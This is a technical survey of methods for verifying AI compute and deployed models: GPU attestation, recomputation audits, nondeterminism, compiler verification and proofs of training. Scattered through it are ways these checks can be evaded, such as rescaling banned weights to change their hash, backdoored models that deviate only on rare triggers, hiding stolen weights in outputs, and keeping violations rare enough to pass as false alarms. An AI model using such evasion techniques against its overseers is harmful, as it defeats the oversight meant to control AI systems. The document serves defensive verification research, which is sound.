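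Sensors can also check whether a chip's activity looks like the declared work, without estimating the amount of compute. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a chip's electric current with reference recordings of the declared jobs. In a test with one GPU and a small model of 168 million parameters, it flagged every type of hidden training. It was also in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared non-AI work. An alarm therefore means only that something undeclared is running. Compute accounting needs to detect exactly that, but operators would have to declare every minor maintenance job or face constant alarms.

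### Limiting the output that no declared work explains

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, replaces the claim that nothing else ran with the weaker claim that any other computation could have sent only a small amount of its results out of the cluster. In the proposed design, all traffic from the developer's isolated machines passes through the verifier's device, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the developer must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well.

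If the permitted computation gives the actual output a probability *p*, the output can leak at most −log₂ *p* bits that the computation doesn't explain. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a completely unexplained token can carry about 17 bits. If the computation gives each actual token a probability of 99%, that falls to about 0.0145 bits. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 6.5 × 10^12 bits. Leaking them would take about 380 billion completely unexplained tokens, or about 450 trillion tokens at 0.0145 bits each.

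Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use recomputation in a similar way against thieves who hide stolen weights in a model's ordinary answers. In the best case, the recomputation matches the output exactly, which leaves no room for hidden data. The experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduced language models' outputs bit for bit across four kinds of Nvidia chip (L40, L40S, A100 and H100), once the checker knew the settings that affect rounding.

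The ICML design offers three ways to recompute an output without exposing secrets. The developer can recompute it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can recompute it inside an enclosure that the developer controls, or the developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof. The limit on leakage per checked output is mathematically proven. Extending that limit to all outputs relies on statistical inference from random checks, and keeping the machines isolated relies on physical security. The design has no published measurements yet, only a plan for a prototype.

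Limiting the output is also a weaker guarantee than limiting the compute. A hidden run that answers a yes-or-no question needs to leak only one bit, and a secretly trained model could stay inside the cluster until its owner leaves the agreement and ignores the monitoring.

### A low-trust system and the objections to it

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026 working draft), Cankaya combines these ideas into a system for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. Cankaya expects that verifying only the total FLOPs of a training run would not be enough, because the total gives little information about, for example, whether a developer deployed an unapproved model. The system therefore collects evidence that can identify each pass through a model.

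Network taps copy the traffic on the data centre's cables and send the verifier only signed hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside the facility. This environment repeats the computation and releases only a result in an agreed format. Each side checks the results on its own hardware, so the only parts both must trust are simple optical components that both can inspect.

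Recomputation can't expose information hidden in the timing of messages, the shape of the light signal or network headers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway that erases these channels (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). They estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

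Random sampling keeps the number of checks low, because the number needed for a given level of confidence does not grow with the size of the facility. Cankaya also relies on deterrence, since a state that wants to keep its cheating secret must avoid detection every time. All this depends on physical security. Cameras or guards monitor who enters and which machines they touch, sensors pick up suspicious radio or sound signals, and inspectors check the wiring. Cankaya thinks the system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these figures are targets. Nobody has yet built the whole system and measured its cost.

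Cankaya asked readers for objections, and one argued that exact recomputation would be a far greater burden than the draft implies. Every part of the software has to give identical results, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the custom kernels and the data pipeline. Some operations have no deterministic version, vendors keep much of the code closed, and any update can break the match without anyone noticing. Developers would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it. Because this burden falls on legitimate and forbidden work alike, the reader expected both to move to unmonitored hardware.

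Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and pointed to tests on several generations of chips. The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the steps before it. This seems fair given the evidence so far, because the bit-exact results concern inference only.

The system can also raise false alarms, because a mismatch can come from a faulty memory chip or a bug in the checking software as well as from cheating. Cankaya acknowledges that the two sides would need an agreed procedure for finding the cause. Readers pointed out that if false alarms are regular, verifiers will learn to dismiss them, and a cheater can keep violations rare enough to be mistaken for false alarms. The claim that a single detection is enough to deter cheating holds only if the verifier can tell a detection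 from an error.

Another reader noted that the system fails if a government and its companies together build a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, but thought the problem called for political solutions more than technical ones and left it out of the draft.

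## Showing that the approved program and weights are the ones running

A complete count of a cluster's operations does not show which model performed them. Suppose a developer claims that a server runs binary B with weights W. Publishing hashes of B and W makes the claim exact, and comparing hashes is easy, but establishing what the server holds is hard because an operator can hash the approved files and then run different ones. The usual solution is remote attestation, in which a chip sends a distant verifier signed hashes of what it loaded.

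### From power-on to a signed report

Nvidia has offered attestation since its H100 chip, as part of "confidential computing", which protects a customer's code and data from whoever operates the machine. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process for a single GPU is the same on the newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Rubin generation as supporting confidential computing too.

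The process combines secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot refuses to start any firmware (the low-level code that runs a chip's own controllers) without a valid signature from Nvidia. Measured boot records a hash of each component. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the sequence on an H100 by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with patents and other public material:

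1. A small security processor on the GPU starts from code fixed in the silicon, which checks the signature on the processor's firmware. Some boards have an external chip that checks it as well.
2. The driver, which is the software on the CPU that controls the GPU, sends over the first part of the firmware for the GPU's control processor. The security processor checks the signature before this part can run.
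3. The first part then checks and loads the rest of the control firmware.
4. The GPU mixes a secret burned into its fuses with hashes of the firmware to derive a signing key, called the attestation key. A permanent identity key, which Nvidia burns into each chip, signs a certificate for it.

To check the result, the verifier first sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). The GPU includes this number in its signed report, so an operator can't reuse an old report. Gu and colleagues found that the report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.

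The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them. It then checks the signature on the report, downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions, and compares them with the hashes in the report. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

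Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, state that user programs can run on the GPU only after this check succeeds. However, Gu and colleagues write that the machine's user makes the final switch to the ready state. That works for a customer who wants protection from a cloud company. If the user is the party being inspected, the inspector has to obtain and check the report independently.

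### What the GPU's signature leaves out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the verifier returns, including whether the certificates are valid, whether the random number and the hashes match, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. None of these results covers the user's program or a model's weights. A GPU that passes is a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware, but it could be running any model.

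The GPU's report doesn't cover the driver, which runs on the CPU. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user describes loading a modified driver and finding that verification still passed. A reply explains that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The driver also negotiates the keys that encrypt all traffic with the GPU, so a tampered driver could leak those keys.

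The CPU must therefore provide its own evidence. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify that the GPU must work with an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the host cannot read. Intel describes using two independent verifiers, its own for the CPU side and Nvidia's for the GPU.

On the CPU, measured boot summarizes the start-up sequence as hashes in a few registers. Before each new component runs, the component already running hashes it and replaces a register's value *r* with *H*(*r* ‖ *h*), where *h* is the new component's hash, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. Software can extend a register this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program that starts late can't erase the record of its own loading. Reaching the approved final value with different components would require a hash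 collision.

### Adding the program and the weights

A developer can put B into the virtual machine's disk image and have the start-up sequence measure it. B then hashes the weights as it loads them and either stops if the hash differs from the published commitment or adds the hash to the CPU's signed report. B has to hash the copy in protected memory, because the host controls the disk and could otherwise swap the file after the check and before B loads it.

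At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB. A processor core that hashes 2 GB per second would need just under seven minutes to hash it, but a Merkle tree lets many cores share the work. The tree also lets a server that holds only part of the model show that its part belongs to W.

| Component | What computes the hash | Whose key signs it | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
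| GPU firmware and settings | The GPU | The GPU's, certified by Nvidia | Nvidia's reference values |
| Driver, operating system and B | The CPU and the start-up software | The CPU's, certified by Intel or AMD | Hashes of the approved disk image |
| Weights W | B | The CPU's, in a report that B requests | The developer's commitment |

The evidence for W is therefore only as reliable as B, because a faulty or malicious B could report the approved hash and load something else. The verifier also needs to know that users are connected to the machine that produced the report. Otherwise, an operator could show inspectors an approved server and answer customers from a different one. To prevent this, B creates a key for its encrypted connections and includes the key's hash in the signed report.

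Attestation adds little computation. Nvidia claims "minimal performance overheads" for inference on Blackwell, based on its own tests with the model Qwen 3.5. Attesting a large system is harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe set-ups with up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, where traffic between the GPUs is encrypted on Blackwell but not on Hopper. A talk at the CC Summit (2026) still listed it as a challenge to attest the dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches in a Vera Rubin rack as a single system.

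### Equal bits and equal behaviour

Matching hashes show that two files contain the same bits, but files with different bits can encode the same model. In each layer of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the "up" matrix produces 53,248 intermediate values, and the "down" matrix takes them as input. If someone doubles all the "up" weights that produce one of these values and halves all the "down" weights that use it, the two changes cancel out, but the file's hash changes. Doubling or halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so the model's outputs stay the same to the last bit unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format.

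This makes hashes suitable for a list of approved models but nearly useless for a list of banned ones. Rescaling a model's weights gives them a hash that is on neither list. A server that runs only approved weights would therefore reject a harmless rescaled copy of an approved model, but a server that runs anything not banned would accept a rescaled copy of a banned one. Comparing behaviour instead of bits would close this gap, but it would require comparing two networks on all possible inputs.

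A model with unchanged weights can behave differently if the operator changes its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The decoding rule, which uses the model's probabilities to choose each token, also matters. A rule that always picks the likeliest token never starts an answer with the model's second choice, but random sampling sometimes does. If the model has tools, a command it writes can be executed instead of remaining text. An operator can also load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the file W.

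A more useful claim would cover a list of hashes for the weights, adapters, tokenizer, system prompt, decoding settings and tool permissions, as well as the code that combines them. The list still can't specify in advance what users type or what a web search returns. Proving the claim would show only that the parts are the ones somebody approved, so any evidence that they behave well has to come from elsewhere.

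### Why identical requests get different answers

Users who reach a model over the internet often want only evidence that a particular answer came from the committed weights, which is a weaker guarantee. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that these users can't tell whether the provider has substituted a model that is cheaper to run, and that the difference in quality may be hard to notice. Running the request again on the committed weights and comparing the answers is not a reliable test, because the answers often differ even when the provider is honest.

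Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), measured how often a model gives different answers to the same prompt. It sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, set to always pick the most likely token. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

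Thinking Machines Lab found that the usual forward pass of a language model contains no operation whose result depends on which processor core finishes first. Repeating a matrix product on the same data 1,000 times gave the same bits each time. Differences between runs therefore don't come from parallel cores adding up their results in the unpredictable order they finish, which is the explanation many engineers give.

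The same prompt can produce different text because the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, varies. When the batch is small, the software may split one long sum across several cores to keep them all busy, whereas with a large batch each core can compute whole sums. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one is chosen, and all later text builds on that choice. Users can't see or control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the server.

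Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller Qwen model, the time to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved attention step. The lab had done little to optimise the new code, so the remaining slowdown of about 60% could probably be reduced. Another option is to give the checker the settings that affect rounding, as in the bit-exact experiments on four kinds of Nvidia chip.

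### Checks that tolerate rounding noise

*TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) allows for the noise and looks for differences too large for it to explain. As the model generates text, the provider records the largest activations (intermediate values) in its last layer, because rounding seldom changes which ones are largest. Their positions and values are compressed into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for storing all the last layer's activations in Llama 3.1 8B. The verifier runs the finished text through the committed model and checks that the largest activations are close enough to those recorded. This is much faster than the original generation because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them at once.

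In experiments, *TOPLOC* detected every changed model, prompt and number format, with no false alarms. However, *n* tests on honest runs without a false alarm show with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*, so even 3,000 such tests would still allow a rate of one per thousand. A provider could also let a cheaper model write the answer and then run the text through the committed model once to produce the record. The record shows only that the committed model processed the text, so checking how the tokens were chosen requires a separate test.

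*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) checks how the provider chose each token. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, the committed model should pick nearly the same tokens on both machines. For each token the provider sent, the verifier measures how far it was from being the committed model's pick. Rounding noise changes a pick only when two tokens are nearly tied, so the gaps it causes are small, while a different model produces larger ones.

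The method uses the answer itself as evidence, so the provider does no extra work. Using at most 300 tokens, it detected when the provider had compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. It is not an error rate, since the number of false alarms depends on the threshold the verifier sets. A second version, which also sends compressed activations, reached the same AUC with two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less communication than earlier methods.

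The verifier has to rerun whatever it samples, so checking 1% of the answers takes about 1% of the provider's computation or less. It also needs access to the weights, unless the provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which takes far more computation. Both methods are statistical audits, and their published error rates apply to particular substitutions. Someone could train a model to stay within the tolerance on ordinary requests and deviate only after a rare trigger phrase. Random checks would probably miss this for a long time, whereas an attested hash of the weights exposes a change to even one bit.

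### Keys, firmware and physical access

Nertney writes that Nvidia destroys every copy of a chip's private identity key during manufacturing, but outsiders cannot confirm this. Nvidia also signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. If a government forced the company to sign firmware that reports false hashes, every check in the chain would still pass, which is a serious objection for rival states.

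An honest manufacturer can still ship flawed firmware, and its signature on the flawed version remains valid after the flaw is fixed in a newer one. Petrie and Aarne explain that chips with rollback protection refuse firmware whose version number is below a minimum kept in secure memory. Outsiders can't inspect most of the current code for flaws, because the driver module is the only open-source component of NVIDIA's system, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

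Gu and colleagues tested the H100 from the position of a hostile host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the control registers they read returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and Nvidia has not published what these registers do. They also found that some control messages between the CPU and the GPU had encrypted contents but labels that could be read and changed, which could partly undermine the integrity of a computation. They reported their findings to Nvidia. They could not determine how secure the path that carries users' own GPU programs was, because the software is closed.

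A cloud customer may accept that the system isn't meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, since a cloud company has little reason to take its own chips apart. But when a regulator or a rival state is the verifier, the party being checked owns the chips and can work on them in private for years. In 2025, researchers broke the attestation of commercial secure enclaves.

FlexHEG's secure enclosure is meant to protect against attackers with physical access, but it would take time to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with the guarantee hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when manufacturers start work. Adding hardware to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might be able to separate it from the chip more easily. New firmware would be faster still but would rely on the physical protection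 the chips already have.

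## Proving that compiled machine code matches the approved program

A matching hash shows that the approved binary is running, but not that the binary correctly implements the approved program. Developers write a model as a tensor program, and a static bound on its operations is proven for that program. The chip runs machine code, which several compilers produce from the tensor program in stages. If any of them introduces an error or extra operations, a property proven for the tensor program may not hold for the machine code.

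### From PyTorch to Nvidia's machine code

| Layer | Examples | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch, JAX | Open source |
| Compiler for the computation graph | XLA, PyTorch's own compiler | Open source |
| Kernel language and its compiler | Triton | Open source |
| | CUDA C++ | Documented language, closed Nvidia compiler |
| Virtual instructions | PTX | Documented |
| Assembler | ptxas | Closed |
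| Machine code | SASS | Not fully documented |
| Ready-made kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | Closed |

PTX is an Nvidia instruction set that stays stable across chip generations. As Vu and Tan (2026) explain in *Racer*, it is also the lowest level that Nvidia publicly documents. Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, translates PTX into SASS, the machine code that the chip executes.

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways results can change below PTX. First, the assembler may regroup additions when it classifies this as safe. Second, if a developer ships a kernel only as PTX, the driver assembles it when the program loads, so a driver update can change the results even if the program and weights stay the same. A hash of such a binary therefore doesn't determine which machine code will run. Calls to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix products,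 skip most of the open layers because the open program contains only the name of a closed kernel.

### Proving the compiler or checking its output

One remedy is a verified compiler, which comes with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it compiles. Yang and colleagues call CompCert, a C compiler, the first realistic example. Its proof also covers floating-point arithmetic.

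Suppose a tensor compiler contains a rule that replaces *cx*₁ + *cx*₂ + … + *cx*ₙ with *c*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ). For *n* = 1,000, this reduces 1,999 operations to 1,000. The proof is by induction on the number of terms. With one term, both sides are *cx*₁. If the rule holds for *n* terms, adding *cx*ₙ₊₁ to both sides gives *c*(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) + *cx*ₙ₊₁ on the right, which equals *c*(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ₊₁) by the distributive law, so the rule holds for every length and every input. A verified compiler needs a lemma like this for each of its rules, and further proofs for the stages that turn sums into loops and loops into instructions. Nobody then has to check individual compilations, but the proofs take a lot of work, and developers have to use that compiler instead of their usual one.

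The other remedy, translation validation, leaves the compiler unproven and checks each compilation separately. Suppose a program computes *cx*₁ + *cx*₂ + *cx*₃ + *cx*₄ and the compiler changes this to *c*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄). The checker runs both versions on symbols instead of numbers and subtracts one result from the other. The difference expands to zero, so the two versions agree on all inputs. If the compiler had dropped the last term, the difference would be *cx*₄, and setting *c* and *x*₄ to 1 would expose the mistake. The result covers only this compilation, so a sum of five terms needs a new check.

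Translation validation also works on a closed compiler if the checker can read the compiler's input and output. The checker can read the PTX that ptxas takes as input, but interpreting the SASS it produces requires a description of SASS that Nvidia hasn't fully published.

### A sum that depends on its grouping

Both proofs above use the distributive law, which holds for real numbers but not for floating-point numbers. Regrouping a sum has the same problem, and Yang and colleagues use an example with three values: 1,024, −1,024 and *r* = 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. In 32-bit floating point, the next number after 1,024 is 1,024 + 2⁻¹³. Since *r* is only a quarter of that gap, 1,024 + *r* rounds back to 1,024. The two groupings therefore give different answers:

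- (1,024 − 1,024) + *r* = *r*
- (1,024 + *r*) − 1,024 = 0

Both expressions equal *r* over the real numbers, so replacing the first with the second is valid algebra. In floating-point arithmetic, however, a compiler that makes this replacement loses the entire answer. GPU compilers constantly regroup sums. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) observe in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that optimized kernels almost never match their reference bit for bit.

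### Proofs about graphs and training plans

In 2022, Liu, Bernstein, Chlipala and Ragan-Kelley published a set of optimizing rewrites for ATL, a small tensor language, and proved them correct in the proof assistant Coq. This follows CompCert's approach of proving a transformation once for all programs. But Koska, Koska and Koska (2026) point out in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* that the proofs concern a high-level language rather than PTX.

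*TensorRight* (2025) automatically verifies rewrite rules from XLA, a widely used compiler. A user restates a rule in a special-purpose language, and the tool reduces the claim that the rule holds for tensors of every size and number of dimensions to a finite set of bounded cases. The tool verified most of the complex rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier. The proofs cover only the restated rules, so a bug in the XLA code that applies a rule could still produce a wrong program.

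Compiler rewrites that only move data, such as removing two transpositions that cancel out, are correct for any number format, but those that regroup or factor sums are correct only over the real numbers.

TrainVerify, which Lu, Miao and colleagues published in 2025, checks the plan for dividing a training job among many chips. If two chips each hold half of a weight matrix, each can compute half of every sum, and the plan must add the two halves exactly once. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), TrainVerify uses a logical description of the model as the ground truth and checks, stage by stage, that the distributed plan is mathematically equivalent to it. To handle frontier models, it replaces the tensors with much smaller ones in a way that doesn't change whether the two are equivalent. Dividing a sum among chips regroups its terms, so this equivalence,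 too, is over the real numbers. The check also assumes that the kernels on each chip correctly compute the operations in the plan.

### Proofs about GPU kernels

Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, which compares two kernels at the PTX level. One of their examples is softmax, which turns a model's scores into weights that add up to 1. The simple kernel computes *e*^*x*ᵢ divided by the sum of all *e*^*x*ⱼ. The fast kernel goes through the scores once, tracking the largest so far, *M*, and ends up with *e*^(*x*ᵢ − *M*) divided by the sum of all *e*^(*x*ⱼ − *M*). The factor *e*^(−*M*) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the two formulas are equal over the real numbers. Volta derives both from the compiled code and proves that they match.

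Whether two arbitrary kernels are equivalent is undecidable, so Volta accepts only kernels whose thread count, tensor sizes, memory addresses and branches it can determine in advance. For these kernels, Driscoll and colleagues proved that the order in which Volta simulates the threads doesn't affect its conclusion. Every check in their evaluation, which covered convolutions, matrix products and attention, took under three minutes.

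Vu and Tan applied the same idea to 2,408 kernels from 41 code collections. Their tool, Racer, also works over the real numbers. It proved 1,698 kernels (70.5%) equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration without finding a problem in any other. It rejected 499 (20.7%), for example because their memory addresses depended on the data, and marked 197 as possible bugs. Vu and Tan identified 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them new. They estimate that testing every possible input against a reference would have exposed only 47. Each proof covers one set of tensor sizes and relies on the correctness of Racer, the algebra software it uses, and its templates for recognizing functions such as logarithms in compiled code.

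Koska and colleagues need to trust less software, because the small checker in the proof assistant Lean verifies their proofs. They wrote a mathematical model of PTX that treats all floating-point numbers as real numbers, and proved kernels correct for matrix multiplication, attention and a small mixture-of-experts layer. Unlike Racer's results, these proofs cover every tensor size that meets the stated conditions. The proofs took 34,034 lines for 454 instructions, or about 75 lines per instruction, and one advanced matrix kernel of 98 instructions accounts for half of the lines. AI models helped write the proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed.

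Koska and colleagues wrote the kernels by hand to keep them simple, and compiler output is harder to reason about. They proved that a kernel gives the right answer if it finishes, but did not prove that it finishes. They also assumed that ptxas and the hardware work correctly, and that the kernel never performs an operation whose effect Nvidia's documentation leaves undefined.

Two other 2026 projects reason about floating-point numbers. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) translate a PyTorch specification and an AI-written CUDA kernel into Lean and compare them in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested the method on 30 benchmark problems that their translators could handle. The method treats functions such as the exponential as undefined symbols, so a proof holds whatever the function returns, provided that PyTorch and the kernel use the same one.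 It therefore can't prove that *e*^*x*/(1 + *e*^*x*) equals 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), but the two aren't always equal in floating point anyway. The method analyses CUDA source code, so Nvidia's compiler and assembler remain in the trusted computing base.

Yang and colleagues built a tool that checks whether two PTX kernels give the same bits. It reconstructs the tree of additions behind each output and accepts two kernels only if their trees match, apart from the order of the two inputs to an addition. They tested it on 51,152 compiled versions of 47 kernels, and every pair it accepted gave identical outputs on all the inputs they tried. It sometimes rejects kernels that do give the same bits, which is safer than accepting kernels that don't. The guarantee covers only the PTX, because ptxas could still change the tree when it compiles the PTX to machine code.

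### What a tolerance would have to specify

If a developer can't guarantee identical bits, the specification has to set a maximum deviation. For a sum of *n* numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about (*n* − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, however the numbers are grouped. In the example with 1,024, this gives 2 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2,048, or about 0.00024. Both *r* and 0 are within that distance of the true answer. A rule that allowed an error of at most 1% of the true answer would reject 0, even though the kernel that returned it only regrouped the sum.

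A usable specification would need at least the exact formula, the permitted range of inputs, an error limit that depends on the size of the terms, rules for overflow and invalid values, and a model of how the chip rounds. Yang and colleagues had to assume where rounding happens inside Nvidia's matrix instructions, though all their measurements agreed with the assumption.

A limit on the error alone would also accept some wrong formulas. Vu and Tan found a kernel that recovers a variance from a stored value and should subtract a small constant ε at the end. It adds ε instead, which makes the variance too large by 2ε. Tests can miss this because the error is smaller than the tolerance that correct kernels need. Five other bugs they found escaped tests in the same way. Two separate proofs would avoid this problem. One would show that the kernel computes the right formula over the real numbers,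 and the other would bound the rounding error of its particular sequence of operations. Koska and colleagues provide proofs of the first kind and leave numerical accuracy to future work.

The specification also has to account for how the numerical tolerance affects the output text. If every score can be off by up to δ, the model's top choice is certain only when its score leads the runner-up's by more than 2δ. Otherwise, the specification would have to permit either token.

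### Ways around the closed components

Developers can replace some closed parts with open ones. Yang and colleagues worked out how cuBLAS groups its sums by placing 1,024, −1,024 and *r* at different positions among zeros and checking which placements preserved *r* in the result. In one product with 576 terms per sum, this showed that cuBLAS splits each sum into three parts of 192. They then wrote matrix kernels in Triton that reproduce the library's results. The outputs matched bit for bit on all but 60 of 110,813 random 16-bit problem sizes, and a cuBLAS bug caused the 60 mismatches. On larger matrices, the open kernels ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed. But an open or even verified compiler for PTX would still depend on ptxas. Koska and colleagues suggest modelling a fixed SASS binary directly, which would remove the assembler from the trusted computing base but require better documentation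 of SASS.

Another option is to restrict which kernels may run. Petrie and Aarne suggest a library of predefined operations, which could be fairly small because AI chips are specialized. Vu and Tan estimate that a few dozen operators account for nearly all of a language model's computation. A regulator could approve the finished machine code of each kernel and accept only code whose hash matches an approved kernel, so that no driver recompiles anything. But developers rewrite the same operators for every chip generation, number format and type of use. The library would need constant additions, and at 75 lines of proof per instruction, each addition would take a lot of work unless AI systems did most of it.

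Recomputing samples of the results, as flexHEG's guarantee processor could do, bypasses the compiler. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses occasional replay to audit training runs of models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The second computation must not share the first one's flaws, because a checker that also used cuBLAS would reproduce the library's bug and find no mismatch. A checker that uses different software must either group every sum exactly as the original did or allow small differences in the results. Sampling would also probably miss a compiler that misbehaves only on a rare trigger.

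Recomputation seems the most practical of these options today for ordinary compiler bugs, because it needs neither Nvidia's cooperation nor a model of SASS. A short list of approved machine-code kernels protects better against a deliberately altered compiler, but only if somebody can establish what that code does.

### Whether resource bounds survive an unverified compiler

Proving a FLOP cap seems to require much less of the compiler than proving exact outputs. Adding *n* numbers takes *n* − 1 additions in any order, so regrouping can change the answer but not the count. Some bugs reduce the work. For example, when cuBLAS multiplies two matrices of ones and each output is a sum of 8,648 products, every output should be 8,648, but on some chips it returns 8,640. It divides the sum among nine groups of threads, each handling 960 terms, and drops the last eight. The output is wrong, but an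 upper bound on operations still holds.

But compilers can also add work. Applying the rule from the beginning of this section in reverse would raise 1,000 operations to 1,999, and fusion can make a chip compute the same values repeatedly. Padding can add far more. One matrix instruction on Nvidia's Hopper chips always processes 64 rows, so using it for a single-row matrix would make the chip do 64 times the necessary arithmetic. A faulty loop condition could keep a kernel running forever, and a malicious compiler could insert an unrelated computation. A bound proven for the tensor program therefore doesn't necessarily hold for the machine code, even if it usually does in practice.

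Compute caps still depend less on the compiler than output correctness does, because a monitor can count operations whatever their purpose, and the hardware can stop the job at the limit. If the count exceeds the static bound, either the compiler added work or the job isn't the one the developer declared. No comparable meter exists for output correctness, so a checker needs either a proof about the code or a check of the output itself.

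This advantage applies only to upper limits. The compiler can break a rule that requires a minimum amount of work, such as a certain number of safety-training steps, by silently dropping some of that work. A high enough operation count doesn't show that the required operations ran.

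## Proving that a training run followed its declared procedure

A proof of training is meant to show that the required operations ran. The developer publishes commitments to the dataset, the initial weights *W*₀ and the final weights *W*ₙ, and then proves that the declared program leads from *W*₀ to *W*ₙ in *n* steps. This claim can be split into one claim per step, that running the training step on weights *W*ᵢ and batch *B*ᵢ gives *W*ᵢ₊₁. A committed random seed determines which documents go into each batch, and therefore the order of the data. If every step is correct and starts from the weights the previous step produced, the claim about the whole run follows by induction.

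The claim is exact only if the program also fixes the rounding, down to the order of the additions. Otherwise, as *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) points out, there is no unique sequence of results to check against. With the rounding fixed, the claim is decidable, because anyone with the program and the data can repeat the run and compare the weights. But repeating the run takes as much compute as the training did and exposes the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems but requires extra work from the developer.

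### Proofs for small networks

Early proofs of training covered simple statistical models. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) proved that a logistic regression model had been trained as declared. The prover needed close to an hour of preparation for each dataset, then less than 10 minutes to complete the proof.

Proofs for neural networks rely on the fact that checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it. To check whether *C* = *AB*, a verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With *r* = (1, 2), both *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* equal (63, 143). If the prover had changed the 22 to 23, *Cr* would start with 65 instead of 63, and the verifier would detect the error. For large *n*×*n*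 matrices, the check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, compared with *n*³ to compute the product directly.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, used a related method to prove the forward pass, backward pass and weight updates of an eight-layer image network with 10 million parameters. They report that proving takes less than a second per batch of 64 images, although *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) puts the time in the tens of seconds. The network contains a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which simple equations can't express, so the prover commits to the sign and size of each number separately. This splits the computation into independent pieces, which lets zkDL combine the proofs for many layers and steps.

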